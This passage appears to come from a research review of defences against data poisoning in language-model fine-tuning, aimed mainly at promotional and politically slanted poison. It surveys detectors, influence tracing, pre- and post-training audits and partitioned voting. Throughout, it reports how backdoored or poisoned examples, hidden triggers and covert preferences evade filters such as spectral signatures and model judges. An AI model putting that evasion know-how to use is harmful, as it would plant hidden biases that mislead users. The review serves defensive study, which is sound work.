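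| Pythia | Encryption mode | Everybody | 88% | 100% | 55% | 39% |
| Pythia | SSL version | Everybody | 34% | 100% | 21% | 98% |
| Pythia | Encryption mode | Chosen projects | 55% | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Pythia | SSL version | Chosen projects | 45% | 100% | 18% | 100% |

A detector that flags files at random has a recall equal to its false positive rate. By that standard, spectral signatures did no better than chance in six of the eight tests, although they did well in the other two. Clustering beat chance every time but always flagged at least a third of the clean files.

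Newer code models gave similar results. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on three of them, with poisoning rates of 5% to 20% and no explicit trigger. Depending on its settings, the method missed many poisoned examples or discarded much of the clean data, and it flagged many examples even when none were poisoned.

Both methods can fail on images too. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 10% of the data poisoned. Clustering found none of the poison, and spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. The clustering method's fixed minimum size for a suspicious cluster may explain its failure, but the researchers could not explain why spectral signatures failed.

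Draganov and colleagues found that filters which caught cruder poisoning flagged under 6% of text examples with a subtle bias. They also found that activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE did not stop the attack.

*GradSentry* (2026) uses gradients instead of representations. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model. The method measures how evenly that change is spread over different directions. Poisoned examples had a more even spread than clean ones across several models and two fine-tuning methods. The poison consisted of backdoors that altered the model's output, so the result may not apply to a favourable sentence about a brand.

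### Detectors made for unusual text

Some detectors learn what normal text looks like and flag text that differs from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three of these on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean maths examples. The attacker wanted the model to reveal other people's training questions, not to promote anything.

They ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the two together, and set it to flag the most unusual 2%. They summarised the results with F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

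*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A detector called CVDD (context vector data description) had the highest F1, 0.378, when applied to the responses. Its precision was 37% and its recall was 39%. The next best F1 was 0.139, and five of the nine combinations found no poison. A language model that judged each example's relevance, safety and respect for privacy had an F1 of 0.024. Its precision was 1.7%, no better than picking examples at random, since 1.9% of them were poisoned.

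CVDD's precision was about 19 times better than chance, which would make it a useful first filter if it did as well on advertising. That seems unlikely, because some of the poisoned responses in this test were maths questions instead of solutions, whereas an advertisement can sit inside an otherwise normal answer. A recall of 39% also leaves about 61 of every 100 poisoned examples in place, and in several of Furukawa and Oprea's tests, 50 examples worked about as well as larger numbers.

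### Copies and contributors

Detectors for groups of fake profiles look for accounts that resemble one another or share a target. The simplest version for fine-tuning text is to search for near-duplicates, which are examples that share long runs of words. This catches attackers who reuse their text, as some fake Amazon reviewers did. It probably has limited value against a more careful attacker, who can use a language model to write the same praise in many different ways.

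The nearest evidence again comes from Schuster and colleagues' code experiments. Their attack on chosen projects left up to three slightly altered copies of the same file, and in some cases repeated certain lines exactly 11 times. A filter could remove files with these traits, but an attacker could vary them. Schuster and colleagues also tried MOSS, a program that measures how similar two pieces of software are. The the chosen projects shared an average of 42 matching lines with the poison and 46 with ordinary code, so by this measure the poison looked slightly less suspicious than the clean files.

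They also considered the size of each contribution, which corresponds to profile length in a recommender. The poison was at least 800 files. If the attacker put them all in one repository (a project's collection of files), that repository would be unusually large, since only 1.5% of repositories had more or bigger files. But very large repositories supplied about 42% of the code in the training corpus, so a developer could not simply drop them.

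Records of who wrote each example would allow better tests. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that an attacker recruits some of the contractors who write examples for a data supplier. If 100 contractors wrote 100 examples each, and one of them wrote all 25 advertisements for Gibble, a quarter of that person's work would name a company that nobody else mentions.

If 25 contractors wrote one advertisement each, no individual would look suspicious, and promoting the same brand would be weak evidence against them as a group. The evidence would be stronger if the same people also promoted a second obscure brand, as happened with reviewers hired by several Amazon sellers. Extending this from Amazon reviews to fine-tuning text is an inference, and testing it would require a fine-tuning corpus that keeps contributors' identifiers.

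### What a realistic detector would find

No detector tested on promotional text achieved 80% recall with a 5% false positive rate. Even a detector that good would flag mostly clean examples when poison is rare. The table shows how it would perform on a corpus of 52,000 examples, using the largest and smallest amounts of poison for which Yan and colleagues' results appear above.

| Poisoned examples | Poison flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Poison missed |
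|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 416 | 2,574 | 14% | 104 |
| 26 | 21 | 2,599 | 0.8% | 5 |

With 26 poisoned examples, a reviewer would have to read about 125 flagged examples to find each poisoned one. For half the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.8% in the first case and to 0.04%, or about one clean example in 2,500, in the second.

Requiring two detectors to flag an example would help if their mistakes were unrelated. Two detectors of this quality would then both flag 64% of the poison but only 0.25% of the clean data, raising precision to 72% with 520 poisoned examples and 11% with 26. In practice, two detectors will often flag the same unusual clean examples, so the gain would be smaller.

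Precision matters less if the developer deletes everything the detector flags without reading it, because losing 5% of the clean data does little harm and nobody is accused of anything. The examples the detector misses then matter more. It would miss 104 of 520 poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues found that 52 were enough to make 40% of answers about Biden negative, compared with 44.5% for the full 520. Removing four-fifths of the poison might therefore reduce the bias by only about a tenth. Lam and Riedl also found diminishing returns from adding fake profiles. If there were only 26 poisoned examples, about five would remain, fewer than Yan and colleagues tested.

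### Verdict on each family

| Recommender detector | Counterpart for fine-tuning text | Verdict | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating deviation | Unusual sentiment | Poor for praise; may help with criticism of a known target | Tested on advertising with general detectors; the difference between praise and criticism is inferred |
| Rating deviation | Word frequency | Promising for a repeated, uncommon name; poor for viewpoints and subtle bias | Inferred for names and viewpoints; tested on subtle bias |
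| None | Perplexity | Not useful against fluent poison | Tested on advertising |
| None | Quality ratings | Good against poison that makes answers worse; no better than chance for praise of Biden | Tested on praise and criticism |
| Language model that reads an account's choices | General model judge | Poor | Tested on advertising that the attacker had revised to escape a similar judge |
| Language model that reads an account's choices | Judge with rules for each task | Promising where product suggestions are out of place | Inferred |
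| Principal components | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Unreliable, especially when poison is rare | First two tested on code; all three tested on subtly biased text; the effect of rarity is inferred |
| Unsupervised anomaly detection | Text anomaly detectors | Weak; the best found 39% of the poison | Tested on poison with a different purpose; inferred for promotion |
| Groups of similar profiles | Near-duplicates | Useful only against attackers who reuse text | Inferred, with one related test on code |
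| Groups with a common target | Clusters of contributors | The most promising of the recommender ideas where records exist | Inferred |

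## Can screening start from the entity being promoted?

Recommender operators often find the promoted item first, then the fake profiles promoting it. A language model's developer can try the same approach by finding out which brands, people or viewpoints the model has come to favour during fine-tuning, then searching the corpus for the examples responsible. If the suspected target is Joe Biden, a reviewer can read the few hundred examples that mention him, whereas checking all 52,000 for every kind of bias would be impractical.

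### Comparing answers before and after fine-tuning

The simplest version starts with a list of entities. For each one, the developer writes questions that make the model choose between the entity and a rival, then asks both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If a model that has only been pretrained answers such questions badly, the developer can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to two completions that differ only in the name, as the web-propaganda study did.

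Suppose a developer tests 500 brands with 100 questions each. The model picks one running-shoe brand on 40 of its questions before fine-tuning and on 55 afterwards. It switches to the brand on 20 questions and away from it on 5. The other 75 answers stay the same, so they give no evidence of a shift. If fine-tuning neither helped nor hurt the brand, each of the 25 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 20 going to the brand would be 0.2%. This calculation is called an exact McNemar test.

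That result looks convincing for one brand, but the developer tested 500. The table assumes that each of them had 25 switches.

| Switches in the brand's favour, out of 25 | Chance for one brand | False alarms to expect among 500 brands |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 2.2% | 11 |
| 20 or more | 0.2% | 1 |
| 22 or more | 0.008% | 0.04 |

With 500 brands tested, about one innocent brand would match the running shoe's result by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces such false alarms by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a brand is flagged only if the probability of getting its result by luck is below 0.05 ÷ 500, or 0.01%. That takes at least 22 switches out of 25 here, more than the running shoe had.

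Testing in two rounds recovers some of the lost sensitivity. The first round ranks all 500 brands by their net gain and keeps the top 20. The second round tests those 20 with new questions, so lucky results from the first round don't carry over, and it corrects for only 20 tests. The significance threshold is then 0.25%, and a brand that again won 20 of 25 switches would pass. The questions need to differ in substance, because ten rewordings of one question provide little more evidence than a single version.

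Even a brand that passes may have no attacker behind it, since a corpus full of sincere reviews by runners could raise a good shoe just as far. If the developer has a trusted corpus, comparing the shift with that of a model fine-tuned on it would help. Draganov and colleagues and the web-propaganda study measured preferences in similar ways, but with the target already known, so using the comparison to discover an unknown brand is an inference from their work.

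### An experiment with unknown targets

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Localize-and-Detect*, although they used a list of tasks instead of brands. They fine-tuned 108 copies of a Llama model on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The poison made the model insert particular content, such as a name or a place, whenever it performed one task, such as writing a short verse. The auditor knew neither the task nor the content, but had a list of 141 tasks that included the right one.

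The audit first measures how much the base and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities differ on each task, and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. It then collects 90 answers per task from each model. It raises an alarm if at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers share a word or phrase that never occurs in the base model's answers.

This method identified the right task in 56 of the 108 poisoned models. The attack had worked well in 53 of the 108, with the planted content appearing in at least 60% of answers, and the method identified the right task in 45 of those. It raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models. That model had picked up the phrase "make sure" from honest training data.

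The second stage needed the comparison with the base model to avoid false alarms. Without it, and with the right task supplied, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models instead of 64, but it also raised 96 false alarms in 430 tests on clean models instead of none. When Sun and colleagues skipped the shortlist and tested all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

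This method could miss well-known brands. Three of the attacks successfully planted the word "Birds" in verses, and the audit missed two of them because the base model already used that word. It might miss McDonald's for the same reason. Gibble, the invented company that appeared in 69% of a poisoned model's review summaries, should be easy to catch if the list included summarising reviews. Slanted opinions are harder to catch, since they need not repeat any phrase, and Yan and colleagues' poisoned model was negative about Biden in fewer than half its answers.

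The audit can also miss the poisoned task when the clean data covers many tasks. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, it identified the poisoned task for 8 when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100. Fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour on so many clean tasks that the poisoned one usually dropped out of the top three. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to 8, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much compute.

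### Missing names and narrow contexts

When Sun and colleagues removed the right task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A list of brands has the same weakness. A recommender's operator can check every item in its catalogue, but nobody has a complete list of the things a language model might promote.

A developer can easily extend the list with names that are unusually common in the corpus, the main brands in any product category users ask about, and names the model offers more often than before in reply to open requests such as "recommend a running shoe". Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes revealed a planted preference, but were less successful when a password activated the preference.

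Poison that acts only in some contexts is also harder to detect. Suppose the 100 questions about the running shoe cover ten subjects, and the poison affects only the ten questions about marathons. The model switches to the brand on eight of those and away from it on none. Ordinary fine-tuning produces ten switches to the brand and ten away from it among the other 90. In total, 18 of the 28 switches are to the brand, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 9% of the time.

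The marathon questions alone give 8 switches out of 8, which has a 0.4% probability by chance. But the developer is now testing ten subjects for each of 500 brands. If all 5,000 combinations had eight switches, about 20 would have all eight in that direction by chance. To pass the corrected threshold, a combination would need 17 switches, all in that direction, which would require more questions on every subject. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to choose between testing many brands and testing many subjects.

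### Tracing a preference to training examples

Once a brand is under suspicion, the obvious next step is to search the corpus for its name. Influence estimation instead scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour, whether or not the example names the brand.

The usual starting point is the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change the model's parameters. Take a test question and the promotional answer to it. If training on an example would push the parameters in the same direction as training on that answer, the example makes the answer more likely:

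*fall in error on the test answer ≈ step size × (gradient of the test answer · gradient of the training example)*

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient for "Brand X is the best running shoe" is (3, 1). A training example that praises the brand has the gradient (2, 1), so its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A recipe with the gradient (−1, 3) scores 0, and a complaint about the brand with the gradient (−2, −1) scores −7. The developer would first read the example that scored 7.

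LESS (Xia et al., 2024) makes the calculation manageable for real models, which have billions of parameters, by using a small add-on to each model and compressing its gradients. It compares the directions of the gradients at several points during training and averages the results.

An average can be misleading because influence varies with chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares two whole distributions of similarity between the test answer and batches of data, one for batches that include the suspect example and one for batches that leave it out. The score depends on how easily a statistical test could tell the two distributions apart. A score of 0 means it could not, and a score of 2.64 means that a test with a 5% false alarm rate would do so about 84% of the time.

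One poisoned example with that score was a short story about Biden's childhood in Scranton. The story is mostly warm but ends by suggesting that his memories may be only nostalgia. f-INE ranked it in the top tenth of the corpus. LESS missed it because the two distributions had nearly equal averages, although only one had a long tail.

For the main experiment, Panda and colleagues took slanted examples about two targets, Biden and abortion, from Yan and colleagues' data. They added 50 per target to LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instruction examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and ranked the training examples by their influence on its answers to ten two-choice questions per target. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model trained on clean LIMA, but with only ten questions per target, a few answers account for each increase.

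The top fifth of the ranking for Biden contained more than 60% of the poison with f-INE and 44% with LESS. Chance would give 20%. With the poison for both targets, the corpus has about 1,100 examples, so the top fifth is about 220:

| Ranking method | Poisoned examples in the top fifth, out of 50 | Examples to read for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| f-INE | About 30 | 7 |
| LESS | 22 | 10 |
| Random order | 10 | 22 |

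A reviewer could read 220 examples in a day or two, but about 20 of the 50 poisoned Biden examples would not be among them. The work also grows with the corpus. If f-INE did equally well on 52,000 examples, 26 of them poisoned, the top fifth would contain 10,400 examples, about 16 of them poisoned. A reviewer would have to read about 650 examples for each poisoned one.

Searching for the word "Biden" might well have done better. Panda and colleagues print two slanted examples, both of which name him, and a general-purpose corpus of 1,000 examples is unlikely to mention him often. They did not include a keyword search in the comparison. Influence estimation should be more useful for a viewpoint that people express in many different words, or for a brand with so many honest mentions that they need ranking. It could also, in principle, find poison that never mentions its target, which a search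 for the name would miss. This is untested against Draganov and colleagues' attack, because none of the 11 data-level defences that failed against it used gradients.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than reading time. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) used LESS with a one-billion-parameter model to look for 66 toxic examples among 10,000, which took about 80 minutes. A small text encoder trained to imitate rankings like those from LESS took about two minutes, plus four for setup, and was nearly as accurate, but it performs significantly worse on kinds of data it has not seen before.

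### What the highest-ranked examples contain

An example can be influential without being promotional. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing every sentence they could find with a certain property from a training corpus, then training one model on the full corpus and another on the remainder. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good influence method should rank them near the top.

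The highest-ranked examples were usually relevant, but many lacked the property itself. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the same construction. For sentences with reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could still help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were harder, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." A search for the cause of a brand preference might similarly return many examples that name the brand without praising it. This is an inference, since Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining in small GPT-2-type models.

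Their results also suggest how to improve the search. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods they compared. The most consistent one, K-FAC, also estimates how sensitive the model's errors are to changes in different parameters. For two of the four grammatical constructions, it was essential to compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one:

*influence contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect one*

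The contrast made little difference for facts. A developer who has run the before-and-after comparison already has suitable pairs, because every question offers a choice between the brand and a rival. Subtracting one score from the other should lower the scores of examples that are merely about running shoes, though nobody has tested this on promotional poison.

A developer who reads only the top-ranked examples from one attribution method may miss examples that another would have ranked at the top. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words, and rankings from different types of method agreed little.

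Defining the behaviour by a concept instead of a particular answer also keeps the search on the subject. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) does this with directions in a model's internal representations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. In one example, the model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept-based method pointed to examples about criminality and conspiracy theories.

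They checked the rankings by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Removing the examples ranked highest by concept-based influence reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence, on all four datasets. A shortcut that measures only how strongly each example's representation points in the concept's direction was 20 times faster, but sometimes failed when the training data was unlike the test questions. Removal and retraining would also be a good way to check suspected advertising. If the brand's lead disappears, the removed examples probably caused that lead. The developer should train more than once, since a preference can also change by chance from run to run.

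### Letting the data suggest the target

Someone has to name a suspect before any of these searches can begin. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for one in preference data before training. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as religious text or a refusal.

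For each comparison in the corpus, the method records which features are more active in the winning answer than in the losing one. It groups related features and similar examples, then looks for groups of examples in which the winning answers differ from the losing ones in an unusual way:

*shift for a group = average (winner − loser) inside the group − average (winner − loser) outside it*

The subtraction cancels out a preference for longer answers if they are preferred everywhere, but it leaves a preference for answers that recommend products if they are preferred only when users ask about running. The result is a list of behaviours that the data may teach, each with the examples responsible. This is the closest equivalent to finding a pushed item without knowing in advance which item it is.

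Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to check the predictions. For behaviours that appeared across the dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each one changed, compared with 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. Those prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, a share at which Yan and colleagues' poison was already effective.

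The method showed that training on Dolci leads models to comply with some unsafe requests, to flatter users who propose speculative physics, and to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. Nobody is known to have planted the examples responsible. An ordinary corpus can evidently contain small groups of examples that cause odd behaviour, so a developer who finds such a group needs other evidence, such as who contributed the examples, before suspecting an attack.

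In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues did plant behaviours, by altering 5% of the answers to the prompts. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, and the trained model did so in half its answers on a set of test tasks. Several corrections during training substantially reduced the planted behaviours, but the researchers had specified which behaviour to look for. They did not test whether the search could have found the goblin habit without that information.

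A new brand would probably be harder to discover, because an autoencoder trained before the brand existed is unlikely to have a feature for it. It may still have features for product recommendations or advertising language. The method might then show that winning answers about running contain more advertising, but a reviewer would have to read those answers to find out which brand they promote.

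## Do robust aggregation methods carry over to fine-tuning?

A developer who never finds out which brand a corpus promotes can still try to limit how much a few examples change the model. The recommender methods for this carry over unevenly. Dropping the examples that fit worst would probably fail, because promotional text usually fits well. Training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers by vote sharply reduced planted mentions of Tesla and Starbucks in one experiment, but every answer takes more compute. Limiting each contributor's influence requires records of who contributed what, which most published datasets lack.

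### Trimming what surprises the model

Cheng and Hurley's trimmed recommender ignores the ratings that it predicts worst. The equivalent for a language model would ignore the examples with the highest loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each token)*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss, so trimming by loss flags the same examples as a perplexity filter. That filter would have removed clean answers before it removed the advertisements for Gibble.

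A brand name barely changes an answer's average loss, which varies far more between ordinary answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.4 (a perplexity of about 4). If one token is replaced by a brand name to which the model assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token's loss is 6.9, but the average rises only to about 1.46.

The developer could trim single tokens instead. This would catch the brand name only until the model learned to predict it. It would also catch dates, surnames and technical terms in honest examples, which are often what those examples are meant to teach.

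In the attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, the attacker upvoted answers that the model itself had written, and the false answer had a roughly 50% chance of appearing. Such an answer has a total loss of about 0.69, which is less than the average loss of a single token at a perplexity of 4, so trimming would keep it.

Huber's method of limiting each rating's influence also adds little, because the usual loss already limits each token's influence. When the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, training raises that token's score with a strength of 1 − *p*, which is never more than 1. The strength is 0.999 for a token with one chance in 1,000 and 0.8 for a token with one chance in five, so a surprising token has only slightly more influence than a fairly predictable one.

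Trimming might work where clean examples contradict the poison. If a corpus contained 520 fair answers about Joe Biden and 26 hostile ones, the hostile ones might well have a higher loss in a partly trained model. But Alpaca has only seven instructions that mention Biden, so 26 hostile answers would be the majority, and the fair ones might have the higher loss. This is an inference from how the loss works, since none of the poisoning experiments described so far tested a trimmed loss.

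### A preference algorithm built for noisy labels

Several preference-tuning algorithms change the loss in ways that might limit the damage from bad comparisons. Fu and colleagues compared five of them on Llama-2-7B, using a reward model to score the answers. The poison made the model less helpful or less harmless when a trigger appeared, and the experiment did not involve brands.

| Algorithm | Fall in helpfulness with the trigger | Fall in harmlessness with the trigger | Average fall | Change in helpfulness without the trigger |
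|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 12.3 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 8.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 9.0 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 8.5 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 21.4 |

rDPO is a version of DPO for noisy data, which assumes that random mistakes have reversed some of the annotators' choices. Fu and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable despite this design. It was clearly more vulnerable than IPO but about as vulnerable as ordinary DPO, doing half a point worse than DPO on helpfulness and three points better on harmlessness.

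A possible explanation for these results is that random mistakes largely cancel out, while an attacker's comparisons all push in the same direction. Correcting for the average rate of mistakes does not remove that bias.

IPO resisted the trigger best, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting. However, the case without a trigger matters most for promotion, and there IPO's helpfulness differed from the clean model's by 21 points, more than any other algorithm's.

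Extra honest ratings can outnumber fake ones in a recommender, but adding clean data is not a safe remedy for poisoned fine-tuning data. Adding fair examples about Biden did weaken the bias against him, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples resembling the poison can strengthen its effect by giving the model a contrast to learn from.

### Splitting the corpus and taking a vote

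*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence for image classifiers that does not depend on what the poison looks like. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of *k* partitions based on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on every answer. PORE, the certified recommender, works similarly but draws overlapping random samples of users.

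A poisoned example that the attacker adds goes into only one partition, so it can spoil at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, which reduces the lead by two. The answer therefore cannot change as long as:

*2 × number of poisoned examples < votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up*

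Even when all *k* models agree, giving a lead of *k*, the vote tolerates fewer than *k*/2 poisoned examples. The table applies this calculation to a corpus of 52,000 examples. The last two columns assume a vote of 80% to 20%.

| Poisoned examples | Partitions for a unanimous vote | Examples in each | Partitions for an 80–20 vote | Examples in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 53 | 981 | 87 | 598 |
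| 52 | 105 | 495 | 174 | 299 |
| 260 | 521 | 100 | 867 | 60 |
| 520 | 1,041 | 50 | 1,734 | 30 |

An attacker who alters an existing example may do twice the damage of one who adds or removes an example, because the altered version may belong in a different partition. Levine and Feizi therefore count an alteration as one removal and one addition. The developer could avoid this by assigning examples to partitions according to their instructions alone, provided the attacker changes only the answers.

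A partition of 981 examples could be enough to fine-tune a usable model, since it is about the size of LIMA, though less carefully chosen. Fifty examples would teach much less. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, show what can happen with partitions of these sizes:

| Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy, ordinary version | Poisoned images tolerated | Accuracy, shared-image version | False labels tolerated |
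|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45% | – | 89% | 392 |

The numbers tolerated are those the method can guarantee for at least half the test images. In the ordinary version, using more partitions weakened the guarantee because the models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree. In the other version, every model first learned from all the images without their labels, then from the labels in its own partition. This version stayed accurate with 1,000 partitions, but its guarantee protects only against false labels.

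Fine-tuning resembles the shared-image version in one respect, since every model starts from the same pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal. Small partitions may therefore harm these models less than they harmed the ordinary image classifiers, though this is an inference. The guarantee would not cover poison in the pretraining data, which would affect all the models.

The number of examples a model needs limits this approach. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimate the largest useful number of partitions by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a model needs 1,000 examples, a corpus of 52,000 can support 52 partitions and tolerate at most 25 poisoned examples. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence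 could improve on this kind of voting by more than a constant factor when the models learn from as few examples as possible.

A larger corpus makes detection harder but helps with voting. If 250 examples are enough for an attack whatever the size of the corpus, a developer with 5 million examples could use 501 partitions of nearly 10,000 each.

### Voting on free text

Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so their votes are easy to count. If 53 language models each recommend a running shoe, they may write 53 different paragraphs, so each paragraph gets one vote and none wins.

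In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time, and all the models then continue from the winning token. A changed token can alter everything after it, so the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the weakest guarantee among its tokens. Each step also can't begin until every model has finished the previous one. Voting on phrases of 5 to 20 tokens is faster but divides the votes among more alternatives.

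Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, where the attacker cannot change the text at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular unwanted text. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote for Shoe A and 6 for Shoe B. An attacker could make Shoe B win by changing five votes, but would have to change eight to make Shoe C win, because Shoe C starts with none. A developer worried about Shoe C can therefore rely on the larger number, but has to name Shoe C to calculate it.

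Voting gives much weaker protection when honest opinion is divided. If the votes for five shoes are 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, an attacker can make the last shoe win by switching two votes to it, one of them from the leader. Questions about which product to buy often have several good answers, so voting may be least effective on the questions that promoters would gain most from manipulating.

In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of models using software tools into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each partition. The copies then voted on which tool to use. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test question, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, almost the maximum possible with 500 models, to change the vote to a different valid tool.

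Choosing a tool is more like choosing a label than writing an essay. For open-ended answers, Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset into 20 partitions. With OLMo-1B, the basic method could guarantee that, on average, only the first six tokens of an answer would stay unchanged if one example were poisoned, and only half a token if nine were. A second round of voting between the leading tokens raised these averages to about eight tokens and 0.8.

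In practice, the vote worked much better than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with Fu and colleagues' attack, then compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models. The table gives some of the results for answers generated with fairly high randomness. Each figure is the increase in mentions of the target, in percentage points, when the trigger was present.

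| Model | Target | One model | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 37.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3 | 1.1 |

This is the most direct evidence that robust aggregation can reduce promotion in a language model. The guarantee cannot explain the result, because it covers at most nine poisoned examples here, and 10% of the data is thousands of examples. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly, every model trained on some of them.

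The way votes combine may explain part of the improvement. If each of 20 models independently has a 30% chance of naming a brand at some point, a majority (at least 11) will name it only about 2% of the time. If the chance is 70%, a majority will name it about 95% of the time. Voting may thus remove a weak preference and strengthen one that most of the models already share. Each model also saw far fewer poisoned examples than the single model did, which probably helped.

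The computation required is a serious obstacle. On one graphics processor, the 500 tool-using models took 150 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers of each model made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median number of poisoned examples tolerated fell from 249 to 163. Running the models in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

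Wang and Feizi reduced the computation needed for image classifiers by making each network smaller. Training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours in total, versus 5.3 hours for one large network, although classifying an image still took several times as long. A developer who starts from a pretrained language model cannot shrink it so easily.

### Agreement between suppliers

Random partitions work badly against a supplier who poisons many examples, because those examples end up in many partitions. If one of 100 contractors wrote all 25 advertisements for Gibble, they could spoil 25 partitions, and even an otherwise unanimous vote would need 51 partitions to withstand them. If the developer instead kept each contractor's examples together, the advertisements would spoil only one partition, and three partitions would be enough. This calculation applies the same guarantee to contributors instead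 of examples. Grouping by contractor gives no advantage if 25 contractors wrote one advertisement each.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested a related method that needs only one model to answer users. They fine-tuned a separate "teacher" model on each supplier's data, used the behaviour the teachers shared to generate new training answers, and trained a new "student" model on those answers.

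One of their rules compares each teacher's token probabilities with those of the model before fine-tuning. If every teacher raised a token's probability, the rule keeps the smallest rise. If some raised it and others lowered it, the rule uses the original probability. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the original model names Brand X 5% of the time after "I recommend". One supplier's data raises that rate to 60%, and another's leaves it at 5%. Averaging the two teachers' probabilities would give 32.5%, but the consensus rule would give about 5%. If the second supplier's data had raised the rate to 30%, the rule would give about 30%.

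The most relevant test involved preferences that nobody could see in the data. Two datasets taught the student model to end its answers with a joke, but number sequences in one also carried a hidden preference for pandas, and those in the other a hidden preference for eagles. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its combined preference for the two animals was only about half a percentage point above normal. Neither the detectors nor the data needed to identify the animals, so the method is worth testing against the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted.

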